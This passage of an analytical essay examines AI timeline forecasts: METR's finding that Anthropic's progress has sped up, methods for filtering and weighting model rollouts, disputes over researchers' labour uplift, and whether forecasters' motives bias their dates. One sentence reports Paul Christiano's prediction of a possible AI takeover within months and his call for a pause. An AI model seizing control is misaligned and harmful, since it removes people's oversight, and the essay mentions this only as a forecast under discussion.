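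A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress would require a far larger speed-up of researchers' work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why with an example in which AI doubles the overall pace. AI gets better partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers improve the software. If software normally supplies two thirds of the progress and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2.

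Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally and progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling the pace of improvement without more computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she gets a labour uplift of about 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to perhaps 10, because researchers who have been moving faster for months have already made more of the easy discoveries. An uplift of 10 means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in one another's way.

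Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, and Cotra thinks this matches her estimate surprisingly well. She calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

### Keeping only the rollouts that matched

Lifland's group mainly wanted to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher bar than the Automated Coder, which only has to replace software engineers. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably arrive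 in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

They reached this partly by filtering. They left their model and its range of inputs as they were, and kept only the rollouts in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. They compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends AI's recent progress at choosing and interpreting experiments in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
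| Labour uplift | Extends staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Extends the growth in how much each capability point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Assumes that AI improving its own software is enough for runaway progress | Sometime in 2027 |
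| Filtered model | Keeps rollouts with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method has two dates because one version allows for uncertainty about its inputs and the other doesn't. For uplift per index point, the December date is based on accepting the staff's reports, and the July date is based on assuming that AI was hardly helping a year ago. Most of the simple methods don't assume that AI will speed up research any further, which makes their dates more impressive. But they rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, so anything unusual about it or its staff's self-reports could skew several of their dates at once.

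The filtered model gives the earliest date, and the delivery-robot example illustrates what might be wrong with it. Suppose the analyst starts from 1,000 robots and runs 10,000 rollouts with a wide range of doubling times. Only 400 rollouts have a doubling time of three months or less. Six months later, she counts 4,000 robots. She keeps only the rollouts that match, which have a doubling time of about three months, and they predict a million robots in another two years.

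Suppose that robots were really doubling every six months, and a company had brought in 2,000 of them from another city. Then the million would be four years away. Her model has no way for robots to arrive from elsewhere, so only a very short doubling time can explain the count, and the filter keeps the rollouts that have one. Running more rollouts would only give her more surviving rollouts with the same mistake.

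In Kokotajlo's version of the AI model, fewer than 400 of 10,000 rollouts would have reached a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. There is some sign that these rollouts were unusual, because the typical one had been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, which is already very fast. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast for SAR moved later.

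In the median survivor, AI also had the research taste of an ordinary human researcher by September 2026, which looks less strange. Halstead had mentioned in the AI Futures Project's August update that, in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research taste, at least for tasks with checkable answers. This independently supports one input that the filter favoured, and similar evidence for the other inputs would be useful.

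Filtering also assumes that the model's structure is right and only its inputs were wrong. If the structure is at fault, the rollouts that survive filtering have the same fault. The forecasters looked into why the measurement was so unlikely under the model, but their analysis was too preliminary for strong conclusions.

### How much error should a forecaster allow for?

A hard filter treats the 1.7 as exact. A forecaster could instead keep every rollout and weight it by how likely METR's measurement would be if that rollout described the real world. Halstead had done something similar in August, when he reweighted rollouts to fit his own judgement about the Automated Coder.

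Suppose that 400 of 10,000 rollouts have a speed-up of 1.7, 2,600 have 1.4 and 7,000 have 1.1. Suppose also that SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 90% of the fast rollouts, 20% of the middle ones and 2% of the slow ones. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of e, a rollout with speed-up s gets the weight

exp(−(1.7 − s)² / 2e²)

With e at 0.3, a fast rollout has a weight of 1, a middle one 0.61 and a slow one 0.14. These invented numbers give very different forecasts depending on e:

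| Treatment of the measurement | Share of weight on fast rollouts | Chance of SAR by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 4% | 10% |
| Allow an error of 0.3 | 14% | 24% |
| Allow an error of 0.15 | 53% | 57% |
| Hard filter | 100% | 90% |

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to an error of roughly 0.33 in the total pace, or about 0.27 in AI's part of it. This doesn't include any uncertainty about the 80%, so 0.3 is not an especially large error to assume.

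A good objection to the weighted answer is that it stays low because the model started with so few fast rollouts, and a surprise this large is a reason to doubt the model, by the same two-way update as before. If the forecaster decides that 2,000 rollouts should have been fast, 3,000 middle and 5,000 slow, the same error of 0.3 gives 48% instead of 24%. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 can reasonably argue that the simple extrapolations justify a change like this, but they should make that argument openly rather than skip it by using a hard filter.

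### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, using a labour uplift of 7, which was enough to give an AI speed-up of about 1.6 times. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that an uplift of 7 implies Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree, so he rejects that figure.

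The reasoning uses a formula from Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Making labour 7 times as fast multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. To cancel that out, computing power would have to fall by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, a 91% loss. The 98% figure is consistent with assuming that doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times the staff. A sevenfold speedup is then worth 49 times the staff, so a company could keep one researcher in 49. Without that assumption, the company could still lose 86% of its researchers, so the startling result comes mostly from the sevenfold speedup.

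Like the mayor's argument about the robots, this one rejects a premise because the conclusion looks false. On its own, it comes close to assuming the answer. A company with SAR would give up all its researchers before giving up its AI, so if SAR is a year away, companies should soon be willing to give up 98% of theirs. Anyone who finds that absurd has more or less already decided that SAR is not close.

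OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and their answers strengthen the argument. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. With the same formula, the first answer implies an uplift of about 1.34 and the second about 1.29, which are reassuringly close. An uplift of 1.3 would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, but not by much.

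The survey tests the 98% only indirectly, because giving up the newest AI for GPT-5.2 is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI entirely. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift from AI would be nearly 2. The survey is more relevant to recent acceleration, because METR was also asking what had changed since late 2025. However, the survey comes from a different company, and respondents may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues.

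Still, it is probably better evidence than the polls at Anthropic, where staff reported their uplift with emoji reactions. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages big answers, and that people who say "12 times" wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive. AI helped him write his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, but he doesn't think it makes all his work five times as fast. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly for its small sample and its framing.

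Some evidence also suggests that 1.3 is too low for Anthropic. The company reported that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone give researchers an uplift of more than 2. That assumption is doubtful, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. He also compares against a period with little AI help, so his figure and OpenAI's could both be right.

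Tadepalli has another explanation for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but he says it didn't rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more experiments to run. Doubling that computing power relative to its old trend would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. In his later post, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

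It is possible to work out how much this would matter. If software supplies two thirds of progress, which reproduces his 1.24, an overall pace of 1.9 requires software to improve 2.35 times as fast. Ignoring the growing difficulty of discoveries, the formula gives these labour uplifts:

| Overall pace | With experiments on trend | With twice the computing power for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 4.7 | 2.7 |
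| 1.4 times | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Tadepalli's sceptical explanation is consistent if the true pace is 1.4 times the old one, which is METR's figure when other companies are included, and Anthropic has doubled its experiments relative to trend. An uplift of 1.3 would then be enough to explain the pace. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, it would require an uplift of 2.7 even with doubled experiments. Researchers should then be willing to give up about 86% of their colleagues or 70% of their computing power, far more than OpenAI's researchers said they would.

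Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiments, and infers from what would make sense for the company that they grew. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still part of the cause of the acceleration. The distinction between AI and computing power matters for a forecast mainly because computing power costs money and takes time to build, so the acceleration that comes from it may be harder to keep up. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing how much its experiments grew and asking its staff OpenAI's question.

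### Should anyone have needed METR's report?

Mowshowitz thinks most people who changed their minds in November were late to do so. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He made only minor changes to his own views.

There was earlier evidence of a speed-up. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. In August it had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this claim was less confident in the private version, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*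 (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

The AI Futures Project had also seen some of this kind of evidence. In August, Kokotajlo had set coding uplift at 2, half of what Anthropic's staff reported, after also weighing lower estimates from METR and Greenblatt. Discounting a company's claims about itself is reasonable, and METR's report was stronger evidence than another such claim because outsiders wrote it. But if METR is right, the discount was much too large, and Mowshowitz has a point that one more set of data shouldn't have changed people's views so much.

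He also worries that some of them have now gone too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli similarly complains that people's updates are suspiciously asymmetric, and he thinks they are neglecting the evidence from Google DeepMind. Its public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is hard to explain if the company with the best internal AI pulls steadily ahead. He admits that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

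The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is much more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, he predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. METR's measurement can support only the first part of such a forecast. It concerns how fast AI is improving at well-specified tasks and how much AI helps with AI research. It doesn't show whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything.

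Lifland's group gives a 35% to 65% chance of that broader AI before 2028. If SAR arrives in 2027, that would leave only months to get from SAR to the broader AI. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slower progress usually doubt this step, because AI may need data from fields where it is slow to collect. Someone who held that view in October could accept every number in METR's report and move their date for SAR years earlier, yet have no reason to change their estimate of how long the step will take.

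## Do forecasters reach the conclusions they want?

People who disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive often attribute each other's forecasts to motive. Sceptics suspect that anyone who expects it next year is raising money or hoping for salvation. Those forecasters reply that the sceptics want a quiet life or are afraid of looking silly. Some of these charges are probably true of some people, but to test one we first have to work out how the motive would change the forecast date.

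| Alleged motive | Dates it favours | What we should find if it is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of living to see the technology | Early | Dates fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death, so older people give nearer ones |
| Wish to work on something important | Near, but too far off to be proved wrong soon | Researchers put the technology the same number of years away in every decade, and outsiders don't |
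| Funding | Early | People who raise money for AI give earlier dates than equally informed people who don't |
| Fear | Early, if fear makes a threat feel close | People who expect disaster give earlier dates than equally informed people who expect benefits |
| Comfort | Late or never | People are slowest to expect the changes that would upset their own lives |
| Respectability and fear of ridicule | Close to what colleagues say | Forecasts move when colleagues' opinions move |

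Fear is the least useful of these explanations because it could account for almost any predicted date, since a frightened person may also refuse to think about the threat. The effect of funding is hard to test because it requires comparing "equally informed" people with different amounts of money at stake, and those with the most at stake often know the most.

### Just in time to live forever

The best-known accusation is that forecasters who hope to escape death predict that this will become possible within their own lifetimes. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared them with the year each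 predictor would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that the two years matched for every predictor.

Maes didn't keep her data, so Kelly collected a set of predictions himself about when the singularity would happen, by which he meant the arrival of superhuman AI and the unimaginable changes after it. Half of the people who made them expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. He proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most of the favourable predictions people make about technology are for dates within their own lifetimes.

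This is a much weaker finding than Maes's, because a thirty-year-old who lives to 100 has seventy years left, and most predicted dates are closer than that. Kelly also suggests a cause that doesn't involve a wish for immortality, which is that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate when the predictor would die, and they compared that year with the predicted one. The two were within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases (22%). Some would match by chance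 alone. If the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17%, or 9 of the 55, would be within five years.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a later analysis by AI Impacts, uses a newer version of the same database. If everyone predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own life, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by about a year, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be near −1. The actual correlation is −0.017, so knowing someone's age is practically no help in guessing their prediction.

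Maes may still have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, points out that copying a mind into a computer might directly save someone from death, while human-level AI wouldn't. It also suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. Some of the best-known forecasts that AI will arrive soon would count against such a link. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and call for an urgent pause, so it is hard to argue that they chose the date out of hope.

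Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The cynical explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career. That wouldn't explain why non-experts chose similar dates, since most had no research career to protect.

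A more mundane explanation is that forecasters had little evidence to work from. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict the date of human-level AI get almost no such feedback. People may simply say "twenty years" when they think something is possible but can't see how to do it.

### Who becomes an AI expert?

A group's forecasts can be biased even if every member is honest. Suppose a hundred students guess when AI will match human abilities, and their guesses are too early as often as they are too late. The twenty with the earliest guesses find the subject exciting and become AI researchers. A journalist who surveys only AI researchers will get dates that are too early.

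AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that something like this has happened in AI, especially among people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the median prediction made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. Researchers made 29 of the 41 recent predictions in the database, so their views dominate any average.

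AI Impacts concluded that predictions were probably decades too early, but acknowledged that greater knowledge could explain the same gaps. Given progress since then, greater knowledge seems the better explanation. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check these dates yet, but moving the AGI researchers' date of 2033 two decades later would give 2053, well outside the range that most close observers of AI now expect.

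Lifland made a correction of this kind. In the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, he recalls that his median in 2021 was about 2060, and that he generally assumed people interested in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards early dates. In 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, and by April 2025 his median was 2031. He had reason to suspect bias, but correcting for it seems to have made his forecast worse.

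Selection can also affect who answers a survey. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This doesn't rule out the possibility that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers. But even if they are, their optimism hadn't led them to anticipate the views they would hold a year later. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey the year before.

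Forecasters' estimates also shift with the people they talk to. One contributor to *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says his median for superintelligence is decades away after talking to certain colleagues and less than ten years away after talking to Kokotajlo. Lifland thinks his own median fell to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. A wish to fit in could explain these shifts, but so could hearing different good arguments from each group.

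### Why a probability shouldn't drift predictably

We can also look for bias in how one forecaster's probabilities change. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her probability to be higher next year, she already has a reason to raise it now.

Suppose she gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2035. An important test of AI is due next year, and she thinks a strong result and a weak one are equally likely. She would raise her forecast to 40% after a strong result and lower it to 10% after a weak one. With X for AGI by 2035 and E for a strong result:

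P(X) = P(E) × P(X|E) + P(not E) × P(X|not E) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Her 20% contradicts her other numbers. She should say 25% today, or decide that one of the others is wrong.

The rule applies only to the average, so she can still think her forecast will probably move in a particular direction. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough that would raise her forecast from 20% to 65%, and a 90% chance of an ordinary year that would lower it to 15%. She will probably lower her forecast next year, but 20% is correct today because it is the average of 65% and 15%, weighted by their chances.

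The rule also applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to medians, which can move later just because time passes. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. At the start of 2026, the median is mid-2032 and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 41%. If 2026 passes without AGI, the median moves to mid-2033 and the chance by the end of 2030 falls to 34%. The forecaster has made no mistake, since she also allowed for a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 41%.

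This makes it harder to catch people who keep postponing a date. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier article by the writer Benjamin Todd, found it suspicious that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like AGI in two to three years and gave the same estimate twenty months later. But if Amodei's honest median was two and a half years, and he thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month until it did, then by his own estimate there was a 63% chance that it wouldn't have arrived after twenty months, and his forecast would be unchanged. The same commenter says that Elon Musk predicted nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Those forecasts were clearly too early, but we can't infer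 from this calculation whether Musk believed them.

Studying only events that happened will always make good forecasters look too cautious. If AGI arrives by 2035, for example, even a perfect forecaster who started at 20% will have had to raise that estimate to 100%. A fair test needs many questions, including some about events that might have happened but didn't.

### How three forecasters changed their minds

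The AI Futures Project has reconstructed the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for AGI, which it defines here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
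| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo has revised his AGI forecasts in both directions, which makes his record seem less like that of someone who wanted AGI to come soon. His median moved about forty years earlier between 2018 and the end of 2020, though his first two dates are rough guesses based on the 30% and then 40% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. In 2025 he moved his median about three and a half years further into the future, and the passing of a year would usually explain only about one of those years. He moved his forecasts earlier again in 2026, as coding agents improved and METR published its report on Anthropic.

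We wouldn't expect this pattern if Kokotajlo wanted early dates, or if he wanted to defend a published claim, since he had already moved his median to 2028 before *AI 2027* came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and also because it would have been "annoying to change". The reversals could mean that he overreacts to recent news, which is a different fault from wishful thinking.

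Lifland's record looks more like drift. From 2021 to April 2025, he moved his median forecast for AGI five times, always earlier. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in sixteen, so this is weak evidence that he was changing his mind too slowly. People who work on AI risk have career and funding reasons to think AGI is close, so those motives don't explain why his first forecast was so late.

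Ajeya Cotra has said that she repeated an error in her forecasts. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but she forecast 24 because recent progress might have been faster. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

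Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) doesn't take this number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But METR had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the AI had solved 14 of them at least once. By early March, Cotra expected a time horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year. To grow from twelve hours to 100 by then, the time horizon would have to double a little more often than every three and a half months.

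She corrected her forecast quickly, as the rule requires. The "again" in her title is more worrying, because a forecaster who knows she tends to guess too low should already have allowed for it. She had allowed for it a little, by raising her estimate from under 20 hours to 24.

Some people suspect that her earlier forecasts were later than they would have been if she hadn't been concerned about respectability. The Astral Codex Ten commenter who listed her 2022 revisions thought that social pressure might have led her to a date in the 2050s, since her model had enough adjustable parts to give an earlier one. The commenter couldn't demonstrate this and worried that it was very hard to disprove. Her 2026 error makes this explanation a little less convincing, because by then she worked at METR with people who took rapid progress seriously. It seems unlikely that anyone would have ridiculed her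 for saying 50 hours instead of 24.

Ryan Greenblatt moved in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He became more doubtful even though time horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically.

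He lowered his forecast for 2029 after a good year because he had thought even faster progress was plausible, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. Suppose he had given this faster progress a 25% chance, and would have raised his forecast to 55% if it had happened. For his forecast to start at 25%, it would have to fall to 15% if the faster progress didn't happen (0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%). The 55% is invented, but the reasoning is the same. His earlier forecast already included the chance of faster progress, so he had to lower it when that didn't happen. In 2026, he moved back towards earlier dates when several new models in a row beat his expectations, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

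### Do people react more strongly to news they expect?

Tadepalli complained about asymmetric updates in the reaction to METR's report on Anthropic. Some people posted that the report made them feel physically ill.

A strong reaction can be reasonable, because surprising evidence should change a forecast more than expected evidence. Suppose a forecaster gave superintelligence in 2027 a 20% chance, and thought METR had a 25% chance of finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled. If that finding takes her to 50%, a finding that progress had not doubled should have taken her to 10% (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%). She can check her reaction by asking whether she would have dropped to 10%. If she would have stayed at 20%, either her old forecast was too low or her new one is too high.

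A forecaster should also respond to evidence on the other side, some of which appeared that month. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, but it is a reason to expect less from a given benchmark score. A forecaster who raised her probability after METR's report should probably have lowered it slightly after reading Naam.

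Tadepalli may be right about many of the people he was reading, but his charge is weaker against the best-known forecasters. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt had all moved their dates later. The AI Futures Project used the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" when it shortened its forecasts the next spring.

People who expect slower progress can be one-sided too. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, considered which company might be the leading AI developer described in *AI 2027*. If it were Anthropic, the company's caution would make a sudden takeoff less likely, and if it were Google, size and regulation would. FutureSearch treated this as slight evidence for its original view that takeoff would be much slower. This reasoning is consistent only if other news, such as OpenAI focusing on automating its own research, would have counted against that view.

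### Who was wrong, and in which direction?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with about eighteen months of results. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments), AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd himself.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
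| Score on the FrontierMath benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
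| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders claimed for the next six months would take six to eighteen.

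Todd explains his own errors without mentioning motives. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did something similar in January 2026. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had been thinking of a rise from 10% to something more like 12%.

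These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests because they aren't independent. If AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low together. Forecasts for other periods were not consistently too low. For 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, though the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concluded that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right".

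*AI 2027*'s predictions were mostly too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

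It is hard to tell from these errors what forecasters wanted. Company leaders have the most obvious financial reason to promise early results, and they did predict results too early. But they also know things that outsiders don't, and their errors were small. Superforecasters have no obvious stake in slow progress, yet they were among the furthest off, perhaps because assuming that little will change works well on most tournament questions. Discounting each group's forecasts according to its motives would have given too little weight to company leaders, who turned out to be the most accurate.

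The direction of an error is poor evidence of a motive, because an honest mistake about the trend would produce the same error. Overconfidence is another honest mistake. Carlini (2025) reports in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that he asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answers. On one question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, and he found the same overconfidence on every question. People this overconfident will be wrong in whichever direction they already leaned.

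Comparing errors on different subjects is more informative. Someone who underestimates AI because it is comforting should do so most on questions that affect them personally, such as whether they will lose their job, and less on mathematics benchmarks. But Todd reports that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or GDP by now, while they badly underestimated progress in mathematics. Comfort doesn't explain that very well. The test would be stronger if AI had already put many people out of work, because forecasters can't have underestimated large job losses that haven't happened.

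### Making it harder to get the answer you want

Lifland chose the inputs for part of his model blind, which is harder for a forecaster who already knows the model well. She could ask specialists who have never used it to set the inputs, and publish their original numbers alongside any changes she makes.

Armstrong and Sotala recommend judging non-experts' predictions without knowing who made them. If that isn't possible, they suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and checking whether the argument seems better or worse. For AI forecasts, a reader could imagine that an argument from an AI company's chief executive came from a well-known sceptic, or vice versa. This removes the temptation to reject an argument because of its author's motives, but it also gives no credit for private knowledge or a good track record.

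Forecasters can also guard against predictable drift by writing down how they would respond to evidence before it arrives. A forecaster waiting for METR's next report could list the speed-ups it might find, the chance of each, and the probability of superintelligence she would give after each. If the weighted average of those probabilities doesn't match her current forecast, she has already found a mistake. If she publishes the list, readers can later check whether she changed her forecast as much as she said she would, including when the findings went against her view.

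## What do forecasters do when a predicted date passes or a prediction fails?

A forecaster can promise to lower her probability if a test goes badly, then find she can't bring herself to do it. Psychologists have produced this kind of belief persistence in people with no reputation to protect and little reason to care about the answer.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers told them they had done well or badly, regardless of their answers. The researchers then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their own ability more highly, and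 expected to do better in future, than those given low ones. People who had only watched kept similar impressions of the participants.

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, tested the same idea with a general theory instead of a self-image. Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices and the other was cautious, and half read the reverse. Some students then explained the link in writing. Most of the students later learned that the researchers had invented both firefighters and had given other students the opposite story.

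The students then estimated what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make. The table shows the first figure minus the second, from the later of two experiments:

| What the students did | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that risk-takers fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the cases and never learned they were fake | 54 | −57 | 111 |
| Explained the link, then learned the cases were fake | 39 | −35 | 74 |
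| Learned the cases were fake without explaining the link | 40 | −14 | 54 |

About half of the original gap remained after the admission, and about two thirds remained among students who had written an explanation. The last two gaps would have been close to zero if the admission had worked completely. On this measure alone, the extra effect of explaining could be due to chance, but the effect was clear when Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others. One student, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

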